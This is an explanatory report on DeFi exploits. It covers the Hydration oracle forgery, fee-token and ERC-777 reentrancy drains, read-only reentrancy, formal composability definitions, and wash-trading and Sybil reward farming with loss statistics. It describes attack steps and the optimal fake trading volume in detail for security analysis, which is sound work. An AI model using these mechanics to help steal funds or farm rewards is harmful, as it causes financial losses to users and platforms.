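On 3 December 2026, an attacker exploited the lending and trading platform Hydration with a forged message that carried a false price. Wormhole's network also carries prices between blockchains, and White, in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*, reports that the attacker forged one of these price updates and borrowed against a small amount of collateral that Hydration then valued at billions of dollars. Antipov (2026), in *Нарисовал $2 миллиарда — забрал реальные деньги*, adds that the false price was $2 billion per unit of an asset called SPY. Preliminary analysis traced the flaw to Frontier, software that lets other kinds of blockchain run EVM contracts. Hydration's developers depended on this code as well as their own.

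The attacker got away with about 1,421 ETH, worth $2.23 million. Hydration also had a withdrawal limiter, which restricts how much can leave the platform in a given time. It trapped assets worth about $4.91 million, which Hydration used to repay the fraudulent loans. A limiter like this works even if the price is completely wrong, as long as thieves try to withdraw faster than ordinary users do. KelpDAO's bridge had released almost everything it held in response to a single message.

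Limits and lists of approved verifiers protect a platform only while the people who can change them are careful. Earlier in 2026, Drift, a trading platform on Solana, lost $285 million in an attack that Immunefi attributes to North Korea. The attackers deceived people for six months, then stole the money by manipulating Drift's governance and abusing its price oracle.

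## Exploits that arise between individually sound contracts

Aave's and KelpDAO's contracts both worked correctly when Aave lent ether against unbacked rsETH after the KelpDAO theft. In a composability failure, each contract meets its own specification, but an attacker can take money by using them together. These failures happen when a contract behaves differently from what the developers of another contract assumed. An auditor who reads either contract alone may find nothing wrong.

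### A token that keeps a fee

Balancer pools are AMMs that can hold more than two tokens. In 2020, each pool kept its own record of its holdings, and when a trader paid in 100 tokens, it added 100 to the record. This assumed that the pool would receive all 100. But the contract for a token called STA destroyed 1% of every transfer by design, so the pool received only 99.

An error of 1% doesn't sound like much, but on 28 June 2020 an attacker found a way to make it 100%. 1inch's *Balancer Pool with STA Deflationary Token Incident* describes the steps, which took place in one transaction:

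1. The attacker borrowed 104,000 WETH (ether in token form) from dYdX in a flash loan.
2. They traded WETH for STA and back 24 times, until the pool held only the smallest possible unit of STA, a billionth of a billionth of a token.
3. They sold one such unit to the pool for WETH, again and again. As CertiK explains, the token contract destroyed the whole unit each time, so none of these payments reached the pool.
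4. They took three other tokens from the pool in the same way and repaid the loan.

The constant-product rule shows why this worked so well, although Balancer's formula is more general. Suppose a pool holds 1 STA and 1,000 ETH. A payment of 1 STA buys 1,000 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 500 ETH. If that STA had arrived, the pool would hold 2 STA, and the next payment of 1 STA would buy only 167 ETH. Since it never arrives, the next payment buys 250 ETH, and ten payments leave less than 1 ETH in the pool.

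The attacker drained a second pool the same evening. The Block's *Balancer pools drained of more than $450,000 due to an exploit* (2020) reports that the attack affected only pools holding tokens with transfer fees.

The staking contract of the Sanshu Inu project relied on the same assumption. Qian and colleagues describe how an attacker repeatedly deposited and withdrew a token that lost 2% on each transfer. The contract recorded and returned each deposit in full, so its holdings shrank. It also divided rewards by the number of tokens it held, so the reward per token became enormous. The attacker claimed the inflated rewards through a second contract that had deposited earlier, and made 56 ETH.

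A contract can avoid the problem by comparing its balance before and after each payment and crediting only the difference. But this assumes that nothing else happens during the transfer.

### Tokens that call other contracts

ERC-777 is a token standard that adds features to ERC-20 while remaining compatible with it. During a transfer, an ERC-777 token contract can notify the sender and the recipient by calling them, and each can then run its own code. ZenGo notes that this lets a malicious contract re-enter the contract handling the transfer. A programmer who expected ERC-20 tokens had no reason to think a transfer would run someone else's code.

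In April 2020, attackers used this feature against two platforms that held imBTC, an ERC-777 token standing for bitcoin. The first was Uniswap, whose original contract sent ETH to a trader selling tokens before it collected the tokens. According to BlockTempo, imBTC called the sender before it moved the balances, so the sender could start a second sale after the ETH had left but before the tokens had arrived.

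Suppose the pool holds 10 ETH and 10 imBTC, and an attacker sells 5 imBTC twice, starting the second sale inside the first.

| Moment | ETH in the pool | imBTC in the pool | ETH the attacker has received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| First sale pays out | 6.67 | 10 | 3.33 |
| Second sale pays out | 4.44 | 10 | 5.56 |
| Both token transfers finish | 4.44 | 20 | 5.56 |

Two ordinary sales would have paid 5 ETH in total, and buying back the 10 imBTC would have cost the same. Here the buyback costs only 4.44 ETH, and the attacker makes 1.11 ETH overall and can repeat the process. The real attacker took about 1,278 ETH.

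The next day, an attacker used imBTC to steal from the lender Lendf.Me. Quantstamp's *How the dForce hacker used reentrancy to steal 25 million* traces the theft to a falsified record of collateral. For example, a customer with 100 imBTC on deposit adds 1 more. The lender's contract calculates a new balance of 101 and requests the transfer. The token contract then calls the customer's code, which withdraws the original 100. When the deposit resumes, the lender's contract records a balance of 101, although only 1 imBTC is there. The attacker built up false collateral this way and used it to borrow more than ten kinds of asset, worth about $25 million. The Defiant reports that the attacker later returned them.

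Each party could blame another. HackerNoon reports that Tokenlon, the company behind imBTC, said the ERC-777 standard had no security gaps and blamed its combination with the platforms' contracts. The Block's *Ethereum's ERC777 token standard faces scrutiny after $25M Open Finance exploits* (2020) notes that neither platform had reentrancy protection. A lock would have stopped both attacks, so the platforms' contracts were sound only if it was fair to assume that transfers run no outside code. By April 2020 that assumption was no longer fair, because OpenZeppelin had already published a working attack on Uniswap pools with ERC-777 tokens, after the auditor ConsenSys Diligence reported the flaw. Lendf.Me's developer, dForce, nevertheless accepted imBTC as collateral, which made its existing code unsafe.

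### Reentrancy between contracts

A lock on one contract doesn't stop an attacker from entering another. The lender Cream Finance kept a separate contract, or pool, for each token it lent. In an attack that Qian and colleagues reconstruct, the attacker posted collateral and borrowed AMP, a token that calls its recipient. The call came before the AMP pool had recorded the loan, so the attacker was able to borrow ether from another pool against the same collateral.

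In read-only reentrancy, the second contract doesn't even belong to the same application. It only reads a number from the first, halfway through an update. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SmartReco*, illustrate this with a vault whose exit function does three things in order:

1. It cancels the departing investor's shares.
2. It sends the investor their money.
3. It updates its record of how much money remains.

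Suppose the vault holds 1,000 ETH against 1,000 shares, so each share is worth 1 ETH. An attacker owns 960 shares, posts 60 of them as collateral with a lender, and cashes in the other 900. When the 900 ETH arrives, the attacker's code runs. The vault now has 100 shares outstanding but still records 1,000 ETH, so dividing the ETH by the shares gives a price of 10 ETH per share. At 150% collateral, the lender will lend 400 ETH instead of 40 against the 60 shares. The vault then finishes its update and the price returns to 1 ETH, but the attacker has already borrowed 400 ETH against shares worth 60 ETH.

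This exploit can work even when both contracts have working locks. The vault's lock is set, but it blocks only functions that change the vault's records, and the lender just reads them. The lender's lock is open because nobody has called the lender yet. The vault's developers can fix this by making the price function revert while the lock is set, or the lender's developers can make the lender check the vault's lock before using the price.

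Security researchers first reported the problem in 2022, and Zhang and colleagues put the losses by early 2024 at over $30 million. They ran two existing detection tools on 45 known cases, and neither found any. Their own tool, SmartReco, replays past transactions to see which outside functions supply a contract with data. It then looks for functions that change the same data and tries to call the contract while they are running. It found 39 of the 45 cases and raised five false alarms. In a scan of 123 popular applications, it found 43 unreported cases, which put about $520,000 at risk.

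### ε-composability

A developer who wants to avoid such surprises needs a definition of a safe combination. Babel, Daian and colleagues (2021), in *Clockwork Finance*, based one on MEV, the most an adversary can gain by choosing and ordering transactions. Let S be the current state of the blockchain and Δ the contracts a developer wants to add. Δ is ε-composable with S if

MEV(S with Δ) ≤ (1 + ε) × MEV(S).

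With ε = 0, the new contracts must not raise the adversary's maximum gain, and with ε = 0.1, they may raise it by up to 10%.

The paper's example is a contract that takes bets on a price. It holds 100 ETH, and a player stakes another 100. If a Uniswap pool holds more ETH than BBT, a made-up token, at any time before a deadline, the player can collect all 200. Suppose the pool holds 100 ETH and 400 BBT. A player who buys BBT for slightly more than 100 ETH brings both reserves to about 200, collects the winnings and sells the BBT back. A player who can't raise that much ETH can't win this way, so the same two contracts may be composable in one state and not in another. (The paper sets the threshold at the difference between the reserves, here 300 ETH. That is too high, because a purchase also takes BBT out of the pool.)

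Someone who assembles blocks may not need the money, because they can put other people's pending purchases of BBT first, collect the winnings, and put the pending sales afterwards. Flash loans make capital available to everyone else. Babel and colleagues found that few contracts that depend on each other are composable in this sense. Even two copies of the same AMM may not be, since a difference between their prices creates an opportunity for arbitrage. The researchers also warn that developers have little control over their contract's security, because another contract deployed much later can make it unsafe.

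Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino (2026), in *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions*, raise three objections to this definition.

0-composability limits the total that an adversary can gain, but not who loses it. Suppose an old contract and a new one each hold one token, and a switch in the old contract lets a caller take either token but never both. The maximum gain is one token both before and after the new contract is added, so the new contract is 0-composable, even though its owner can lose everything in it.

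The definition also rejects contracts that are meant to give money away. An airdrop contract that offers its whole balance to anyone who asks increases the total by that balance, even if it doesn't interact with any other contract. If the total was zero before the airdrop contract was added, no value of ε is large enough for the definition to accept it.

The last objection, a practical one, is that MEV(S) depends on every contract on the blockchain, and if the extra gain comes from old contracts, the new contract's developer can't change them. *Clockwork Finance* partly avoids the dependence on every contract because its software analyses a chosen set, but the result then holds only for that set.

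### MEV non-interference

Bartoletti and colleagues replace the adversary's gain with the victim's loss. Their local MEV is the largest loss that an adversary can inflict on a chosen set of contracts while calling only contracts on a given list. It counts every token that leaves the victims, even if the adversary doesn't receive it, so it also covers vandals. S is MEV non-interfering with Δ if

maximum loss of Δ when the adversary may call any contract = maximum loss of Δ when the adversary may call only Δ.

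The restriction applies only to the adversary's own calls, so Δ's code can still call other contracts on either side of the equation. The idea comes from computer security, where non-interference means that secret inputs don't affect public outputs. Here, the adversary's interactions with the rest of the blockchain must not affect how much Δ can lose.

The airdrop passes because anyone can take its whole balance by calling it directly, so no other contract can make the loss larger. The new contract in the switch example fails because it can lose one token if the adversary is allowed to use the switch, but can't lose anything otherwise.

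Their version of the bet is an option contract. The seller locks up 10 ETH, and a buyer pays the seller 1 ETH for the right to collect it if the price of a token T reaches 2 ETH before a deadline. The contract reads the price from an AMM that holds 600 ETH and 600 T, so the price starts at 1 ETH. An adversary with 301 ETH proceeds as follows:

| Step | Adversary's holdings | AMM's reserves | Price of T in ETH |
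|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the option for 1 ETH | 300 ETH | 600 ETH, 600 T | 1 |
| Buy T for 300 ETH | 200 T | 900 ETH, 400 T | 2.25 |
| Exercise the option | 10 ETH, 200 T | 900 ETH, 400 T | 2.25 |
| Sell the 200 T | 310 ETH | 600 ETH, 600 T | 1 |

The adversary gains 9 ETH and the option contract loses 10. (The paper's own totals end at 320 ETH, but its code pays out only 10.)

Suppose T really is worth 1 ETH and the blockchain offers no other opportunities. MEV is then 0 before the option exists and 9 ETH afterwards, so the option isn't ε-composable for any ε. If unrelated contracts elsewhere offered 900 ETH of MEV, the option would raise the total by 1%, to 909 ETH. It would then be ε-composable with ε = 0.01, although it could still lose all its money.

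Non-interference gives the same answer in both cases. The option contract can lose 10 ETH if the adversary may trade with the AMM, but nothing if the adversary may call only the option, since the price stays at 1 ETH. Comparing these losses also shows that the AMM is the cause, so the developer can choose another oracle. If the price comes from a contract that only a trusted owner can update, the adversary's trades don't affect it and the option satisfies non-interference. This holds even when the price reaches 2 ETH without manipulation, because the buyer can then collect without calling any other contract. Under ε-composability, that payout would count as an attack.

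An adversary with 200 ETH could not carry out the attack, because doubling the price takes about 249 ETH. Bartoletti and colleagues therefore define a second version of non-interference for adversaries with unlimited capital, which is the safer version to use because attackers can take out flash loans.

The new definition doesn't fully replace the old one, because it covers only losses to the new contracts. A new exchange that trades two tokens at a fair price loses nothing, but it might supply an attacker with the token needed to exploit an older, badly priced exchange. The new exchange therefore satisfies non-interference but not 0-composability. Someone deciding whether to deposit money in a new contract needs to know whether it satisfies non-interference, while people with money in existing contracts would want to know about 0-composability.

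### Conditions that guarantee non-interference

Checking every possible attack is impractical, so Bartoletti and colleagues prove that either of two conditions is enough:

- No sequence of calls can take anything from the new contracts, for instance because they hold no tokens between transactions.
- Nothing the adversary does with the older contracts changes what the new ones observe when they call them, and no tokens can flow from the older contracts to the new ones.

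The restriction on token flows is needed because an adversary may lack the token an attack requires. Suppose a new exchange sells 10 of one token for 1 of another, though the two tokens are worth the same. An adversary who has none of the second token can't exploit the mistake until an airdrop supplies one, and then the exchange loses the value of 9 tokens. An adversary with unlimited capital doesn't need the airdrop, so the second version drops this restriction. In that version, new contracts also pass if they don't call any older ones.

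Bartoletti and colleagues also partly address the worry about later contracts. If the new contracts and everything they call treat all callers alike, an attacker with unlimited capital gains nothing by deploying another contract as a go-between, because the attacker could make the same calls directly. Under these conditions, a developer can check the new contracts and their dependencies and ignore the rest of the blockchain.

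### What the model leaves out

None of the thefts described above fits the model. In the model, a transfer always delivers the full amount and runs no outside code, which excludes both STA and imBTC. A contract can also normally call only itself and contracts deployed before it. *DeFi composability as MEV non-interference* (Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino, 2023), an early version of the work, acknowledged that this excludes most reentrancy. The theory applies better to manipulated prices, such as those in the second bZx attack.

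It also measures how much value leaves a contract without tracking who owned it. In one example, a borrower owes a lending pool $120 against $200 of collateral. An adversary pushes down the collateral's price on an AMM, repays the debt and takes the collateral. The pool counts as losing $80, but the lenders are repaid in full and the borrower bears the loss. A contract that routes trades between exchanges passes automatically because it holds no tokens, although its users may still get a bad price.

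The 2026 paper lists other omissions. The model holds market prices fixed, so a combination that passes at one set of prices may fail at another. The model also leaves out pending transactions, so it misses attacks on other people's trades, which *Clockwork Finance* includes. It doesn't count tokens that an attacker freezes inside a contract without removing them.

Bartoletti and colleagues show that a blockchain can be non-interfering with each of two new contracts and still interfere with the pair. A developer who deploys both therefore has to check them together, even if each was found safe on its own.

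## Farming token rewards with fake trades, fake users and temporary deposits

Many platforms pay people in tokens for using them. A marketplace might pay for trades, a new blockchain for completed tasks and an exchange for deposits. A contract can't identify genuine customers, so these programs pay for something it can count. Anyone who can produce the count cheaply can collect the tokens, even if the contracts work correctly and the prices they read are accurate. Of all the ways to take money from a smart contract, this is the most similar to how the boat in CoastRunners scored points by circling a lagoon. *Airdrops* (Messias, Yaish and Livshits, 2023), a study of nine token giveaways, cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target.

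### When fake trades pay

Wash trading means trading with oneself to create volume. It pays on a marketplace that divides a fixed number of tokens among traders each day according to their volume. *A Game of NFTs* (La Morgia, Mei and colleagues, 2022) describes two marketplaces with this rule, LooksRare and Rarible. Both sell non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are unique tokens that usually represent digital artworks or collectibles.

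Suppose the daily reward is worth R dollars, honest customers trade V dollars a day, and the marketplace charges a fee f on each dollar traded. Someone who adds w dollars of fake volume earns

profit = R × w / (V + w) − f × w.

The purchase price costs nothing, because it goes from one of the trader's accounts to another. The first fake dollar earns R/V and costs f, so wash trading pays if R/V is greater than f. Each further dollar earns less, since it also dilutes the reward on the trader's earlier volume. The profit is largest when one more dollar earns exactly its fee, which happens at

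w = √(R × V / f) − V.

With a daily reward of $1 million, honest daily volume of $10 million and a 2% fee, the first dollar of fake volume earns 10 cents in tokens and costs 2 cents in fees. The most profitable amount of fake volume is about $12.4 million a day. It earns $553,000 in tokens and costs $247,000 in fees, for a daily profit of about $306,000. The honest traders' share of the reward falls from $1 million to $447,000.

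Competition between wash traders reduces their profits but makes the reported volume less accurate. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that each trader chooses the most profitable amount of wash trading given what the others do.

| Wash traders | Total fake volume | Fake share of all volume | Daily profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $12.4 million | 55% | $306,000 |
| Two | $22.7 million | 69% | $120,000 |
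| Any number | $40 million | 80% | Close to zero |

In the last row, people keep joining until the reward for each dollar of volume only covers the fee, which happens when total volume reaches R/f, or $50 million.

Raising the marketplace's fee to 10% would stop the wash trading, but honest customers would then pay $1 million in fees to receive $1 million in rewards. The condition R/V ≤ f is the same as R ≤ f × V, so a marketplace that relies on fees alone to deter wash trading can't give honest customers more than it charges them, and the program can't subsidize trading as it was meant to.

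### LooksRare and X2Y2

LooksRare, an NFT marketplace that rewarded trading with tokens, opened on 10 January 2022. *The Dark Side of NFTs* (2023) found that NFT wash trading peaked the next day. La Morgia and colleagues examined every NFT transfer on Ethereum up to 18 January. They looked for groups of accounts that passed the same NFT in a circle, then for evidence that they were working together, such as a shared source of funds. By this test, wash trading made up 84.79% of LooksRare's volume in its first days, or $3.3 billion from only 534 NFTs. The figure was 0.49% on OpenSea, the largest marketplace, which had no such rewards.

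NFTs suit wash traders because a unique object has no fixed market price, so two accounts can trade it for as much as they can afford. In one case, a pair of accounts traded the same NFT eight times in less than an hour, for a total of 5,734 ETH. They received LooksRare tokens worth about $1.49 million, or 7.7% of the volume. After the marketplace's 2% fee and about a third of an ETH in gas, the pair made $1.1 million.

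La Morgia and colleagues found 457 wash-trading operations on LooksRare whose owners had claimed the reward. Of these, 365 made an average profit of more than $1 million, while the other 92 lost an average of about $3,400. A trader could lose money if the token's price dropped suddenly or other people traded more than expected that day.

Wash trading is traditionally a way to make something look popular and then resell it, but this was much less reliable than farming token rewards. After fees, about half of the wash traders who resold an NFT on marketplaces without rewards lost money. Resellers have to find a buyer who believes the price, which isn't necessary for collecting rewards.

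Rarible divided its rewards in the same way, and 107 of the 113 operations that claimed a reward there made money. Yet wash trading accounted for only 2.62% of its volume. The formula shows how much fake volume would be most profitable, but someone still has to notice the opportunity and have the capital to use it.

*Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which covered a longer period, attributed 94.5% of LooksRare's volume to wash trading, and 84.2% of the volume at X2Y2, another marketplace that rewarded trades. The reward depended on value, so wash traders made relatively few but very large trades. Only about a fifth of the trades on each marketplace were fake, so counting trades would have made both look mostly genuine.

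LooksRare reduced its daily rewards in stages, and the fake share fell from a peak of 98.2% in January 2022 to 69.5% a year later. The fall fits the formula, since halving the reward in the example cuts one trader's best fake volume from $12.4 million to $5.8 million. *Non-fungible token transactions* (2022) notes that LooksRare also raised its fees, but many people apparently kept wash trading.

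### Polymarket and the reward that might come

On Polymarket, a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if some event happens. Many users expected the company to create a token and give it to active accounts, and in October 2025 it confirmed that it would. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Polymarket charged no trading fees and did not check identities. Without a fee, the condition R/V > f holds for any reward, including one that people only hope for. The remaining costs are gas, the capital tied up and the risk that a stranger takes one side of a planned trade.

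Sirolly and colleagues first scored each account on how regularly it closed its positions. Market makers, who earn money by offering to both buy and sell, also close their positions regularly, so the researchers then repeatedly averaged each account's score with those of the accounts it traded with. An account ends up with a high score only if it almost always closes its positions and trades mainly with others that do the same.

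On this basis, they classified nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume up to October 2025 as likely wash trading. The weekly share reached almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose to about 20% in early October. They stress that these are estimates, because no definitive record shows which trades were fake.

Other tests give much lower figures. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) counted only trades that an account made with itself or that two accounts quickly reversed. These made up 0.97% of trading in the median market. The paper calls this a lower bound, and a farmer who passes contracts around three accounts would escape the test. The median can also be low if fake trading is concentrated in a few markets. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) flagged accounts that did most of their trading with very few others. They were 17.7%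 of accounts but made only 3.9% of purchases by value. This test would flag a newcomer who had bought once from one seller, and miss a farmer who spread trades evenly over ten accounts.

The highest figures come from individual markets. Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026) quotes a Wired report on contracts on elections in Ethiopia and Romania. Researchers found $284 million in questionable trades on the Ethiopian election, and at times they flagged 99.6% of the volume in a Romanian market. Polymarket said it had investigated the Ethiopian trades and blocked the accounts, but did not explain why the trading went on for months. A share near 25% for the whole exchange is plausible, but it depends on a test that nobody can check against known cases.

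### Why many small accounts earn more than one

An airdrop is a giveaway of tokens to accounts that meet some condition, usually past use of a platform. Creating a blockchain account costs almost nothing, so one person can run thousands. Accounts that one party runs while pretending to be many people are called Sybil accounts.

Whether fake accounts are profitable depends on how the reward changes with activity. Suppose an account with activity a receives g(a) tokens. Someone who divides the same activity equally among n accounts receives n × g(a/n).

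| Reward for activity a | One account with activity 100 | 100 accounts with activity 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: 10 tokens per account | 10 | 1,000 |
| Less than proportional: √a | 10 | 100 |
| Proportional: a | 100 | 100 |
| More than proportional: a² | 10,000 | 100 |

Under the rules in the first two rows, users earn more by splitting their activity across several accounts. Projects choose such rules because they want many people to own the token instead of a few rich traders. A proportional reward removes the gain from splitting, but it gives most of the tokens to the biggest accounts and rewards wash trading, as LooksRare's did. A reward that rises more than proportionally favours the biggest accounts even more.

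Arbitrum's 2023 airdrop gave each of 583,137 addresses between 625 and 10,250 tokens, according to Messias and colleagues. Seventeen addresses that each received the minimum therefore got more in total than one address that received the maximum. Uniswap's airdrop was close to flat. The minimum and the median were both 400 tokens, so at least half of the 221,087 addresses received exactly 400.

In *ZAPs*, Akshay SP, Gurukiran S and Paul (2026) present a scoring system from their company, Zeru Finance, that limits how much the largest accounts can dominate. It also limits the total reward for using any one application to that application's share of all volume, so dominating a tiny one earns little. But if activity above some level earns less, a large trader can again gain by dividing it among several accounts, so the system also has to detect suspicious accounts.

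A project can also make each account more expensive. *Quest Love* (Al-Chami and Clark, 2025) studied a new blockchain that awarded points for small tasks during 2024, when 1.2 million addresses completed 80 million tasks. After the company began requiring a balance of about $10 for one task, completions fell 91%, from 268,104 to 23,923. Popular tasks without a balance requirement had no comparable drop. The requirement ties up $10 for someone with one account and $10,000 for someone with a thousand. Such a drop would be expected if most completions came from farmers, but genuine newcomers with empty accounts would also give up, and Al-Chami and Clark could not tell the two groups apart.

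The timing of the activity is clearer evidence of farming. The company announced that it had already recorded the activity that would count towards an airdrop, so later tasks would not count. Task completions fell by 93.5% over about eleven weeks.

### Filters and the honest users they catch

Projects try to remove Sybil accounts before they distribute tokens. *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) looked at groups of accounts that other users had reported to two projects. One was Hop, a bridge whose airdrop required at least two transfers and $1,000 in total volume. A farmer doesn't need $1,000 for each account, because the same money can move through each account in turn.

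Luo and colleagues searched for chains of transfers between accounts in the same reported group, where the transfers took place within half an hour and differed in value by less than 1%. More than half the accounts took part in such chains in 74 of Hop's 150 groups, and in 161 of 198 groups at LayerZero, the messaging system that KelpDAO's bridge used. In 83 of Hop's groups, one address had sent money to over 80% of the others. At LayerZero, the transfers increased after it announced its airdrop in December 2023, while their average value fell. These groups include only farmers whom somebody reported, and farmers who funded each account separately and varied their timing would be less likely to appear.

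LayerZero also invited farmers to report themselves and keep 15% of their tokens. If farmers who stay silent keep everything when undetected and nothing when caught, confessing leaves them with more tokens on average only if the chance of being caught is above 85%. The offer therefore works best on farmers who already expect to be caught, though a cautious one might accept it at lower odds.

Filters also catch honest users. Friends or relatives who fund their accounts from the same source can look like one person. Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, let people appeal after it gave out a token in 2022. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) used the results to label 23,240 of 193,701 addresses as Sybils. It counted an address as a confirmed Sybil if the owner lost the appeal or never made one, which would include honest owners who missed the notice or didn't bother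 to appeal.

Projects can reuse such labels from one another. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) reports that later projects disqualified the addresses on Hop's list. The paper calls this inappropriate, especially for accounts without the regular patterns that indicate a single owner. It is hard to measure how many honest users lose tokens this way, because the only people who know who owns the accounts have a reason to claim they are honest users.

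Even a small error rate can exclude many people if the checks are repeated. *NFT-Based Reward Mechanisms* (2026) models a program in which users must pass T rounds to collect a reward. In each round, the issuer audits a claim with probability a and wrongly rejects an audited honest claim with probability η. An honest user gets through all the audits with probability

(1 − a × η)^T.

If the issuer audits half of all claims, makes a mistake in 5% of audits of honest users and runs 12 rounds, about 26% of honest users would lose their reward (1 − 0.975¹²). If the issuer caught 60% of the false claims it audited, only about 1.4% of farmers would get through, so the filter would work well against them. But an honest user who knows the odds may decide the reward is no longer worth the effort, while a farmer can spread the risk over a thousand accounts.

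### Deposits that leave when the reward does

Exchanges also reward liquidity providers with tokens for their deposits. Mercenary liquidity is capital that someone deposits only to collect such a reward and withdraws when the reward falls.

The best-known fight over deposits began in August 2020, when SushiSwap launched as a copy of Uniswap. Uniswap depositors receive a token as a receipt, which can later be exchanged for the deposit. *On Liquidity Mining for Uniswap v3* (2021) describes how SushiSwap first gave its own token, SUSHI, to people who placed their Uniswap receipts in its contracts, then rewarded them for moving the underlying deposits to SushiSwap. Uniswap's contracts couldn't prevent this because anyone holding a receipt could redeem it.

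A vampire attack copies a project and lures away its resources with higher rewards. According to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024), SushiSwap's attack forced Uniswap to issue its own token, UNI, although the token's purpose was unclear. Many of the depositors SushiSwap was trying to attract could leave again if Uniswap paid more.

A simple calculation shows how much capital can leave. Suppose a pool earns $1 million a year in trading fees and pays another $9 million in token rewards, and depositors can earn 5% elsewhere at similar risk. New deposits will arrive until each dollar earns 5%, which happens at

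($1 million + $9 million) / 0.05 = $200 million.

When the rewards end, the fees alone are enough to pay a 5% return on only $20 million, so nine-tenths of the money leaves. Habit may keep some depositors in the pool, but the same trade has ten times as much slippage in the smaller pool, so traders may go elsewhere, which would reduce the fees.

Such departures are hard to track because the usual measure of deposits, total value locked (TVL), can count the same money twice. TVL adds up what people have deposited in DeFi contracts. If someone deposits $100 of ether, receives a receipt token and deposits that with a lender, TVL can rise by $200. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Piercing the Veil of TVL*, estimated that at the peak in December 2021 TVL was about twice the underlying value, a difference of nearly $140 billion. When the depositor withdraws the $100, TVL can fall by $200, which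 exaggerates the loss. Until then, the double counting benefits a project that advertises its TVL.

One response is to pay more to depositors who stay. *Gasp* (2026), an exchange's description of its own design, proposes rewards that start very small and grow towards a limit. This discourages people from moving their money every week. But once the program ends, a depositor who has earned the full rate for a year must choose whether to stay or withdraw, just like everyone else in the $200 million pool.

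### Whether the platforms get what they pay for

Luo, Kang and colleagues cite an argument by Yaish and others that platforms can use farmers to strengthen network effects, since an active platform attracts genuine users. On this view, the rewards that farmers collect are part of what a platform spends to get attention. Al-Chami and Clark list the reasons projects reward tasks, including climbing public rankings and showing usage to investors. A fake user can serve those two purposes as well as a real one unless somebody checks.

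If a platform wants the fake activity, farming is not an exploit under the earlier definition, because the designers intended it. It can still do harm, since investors may rely on the figures and honest traders receive less than half of the reward in the wash-trading example. But several platforms have acted as if they didn't want the fake activity. LooksRare cut its rewards, LayerZero tried to remove farmers, and Polymarket blocked accounts. LooksRare's higher fees are weaker evidence, because a higher fee also earns the marketplace more from each fake trade.

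Temporary deposits are easier to defend than fake trades. While the deposits are in the pool, real traders get better prices, and a new exchange may need those prices to attract any traders at all. Wash trades give other users no comparable benefit.

Evidence that the attention lasts is weak. Messias and colleagues found that the recipients of Lido's airdrop, of whom there were only 516, sent 65.75% of the tokens to exchanges in their first transfer. The figure was 28.64% for Arbitrum and 13.56% for the exchange dYdX. The researchers attribute most of these sales to farmers, but a loyal user might also sell free tokens and keep using the platform.

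After Arbitrum's airdrop, the number of active addresses stayed about 50% above its earlier level, but transactions per address fell by more than a quarter. Two rivals, Optimism and ZKsync Era, grew by similar amounts without an airdrop at the time. The comparison has problems, since some of the research took place at Matter Labs, which developed ZKsync, and many of ZKsync's new users may have been farming an airdrop they expected. One farmer on ZKsync ran more than 20,000 accounts and set up a fake exchange to help them qualify.

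## What exploits have cost, by type of failure

The usual totals of crypto losses leave out reward farming. Two accounts made $1.1 million, more than most thieves take, by trading one NFT back and forth on LooksRare, but the marketplace paid them under its own published rules and nobody reported a theft. The totals also differ by billions of dollars because the people who compile them count exchange losses, stolen keys and fraud differently.

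### What each dataset counts

DefiLlama's *Crypto hacks* (2026) is a public list of thefts from contracts, bridges, exchanges and wallets, with an estimated loss and a type for most of them. Immunefi used DefiLlama's data to analyse 460 incidents from 2020 to 2025, and its totals cover only DeFi protocols, excluding exchanges and frauds. Immunefi sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they work.

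*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) covers 218 incidents that the news site rekt.news reported between January 2022 and March 2026. Beyer, who works for the auditing firm Oak Security, included incidents at exchanges but excluded "rug pulls", in which a project's own developers steal the money.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, also counts thefts from personal wallets, of which there were 158,000 in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Legitimate Intervention Framework's *The Threat Landscape* is broader still and includes the collapse of the Terra stablecoin and the failures of the companies FTX and Celsius.

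| Dataset | Broadest kind of loss included | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunefi | DeFi protocols | $2.62 billion | $534 million | $680 million |
| Beyer | Exchanges | $2.91 billion | $1.08 billion | $2.36 billion |
| Chainalysis | Personal wallets | – | $3.38 billion | $3.41 billion |
| Legitimate Intervention Framework | Collapsed currencies and companies | $30.15 billion | $2.15 billion | – |

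The Chainalysis figures come from The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025), and the 2025 figure covers the year only through early December.

From 2024 to 2025, losses rose 27% by Immunefi's count, 119% by Beyer's and 1% by Chainalysis's. Much of the disagreement comes from the theft of $1.43 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. That is more than the increase in Beyer's total. Immunefi excludes the theft. Chainalysis includes it, but its 2024 figure was already high because thefts from personal wallets made up 44% of it.

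### Losses from DeFi protocols

Immunefi's figures are the most relevant to contract code. They show a large change in how thieves took money from DeFi.

| Type of attack | Earlier share of losses | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flash loans | 54% (2020) | Under 1% |
| Bridges | 73% (2022) | 3% |
| Stolen keys | 28.7% (2022) | 8.1% |
| Logic flaws in single protocols | – | 89% |

Bridges account for nearly all of the fall in DeFi losses between 2022 and 2025. Nine bridge attacks cost $1.9 billion in 2022, while bridge losses in 2025 were about $20 million, or 3% of that year's total. The theft from KelpDAO's bridge in April 2026 then cost $292 million by itself. Immunefi concludes that DeFi is becoming safer, and credits better oracles, reentrancy guards, audits and rewards for reporting bugs, but losses outside bridges fell only 7%, from roughly $710 million in 2022 to $660 million in 2025.

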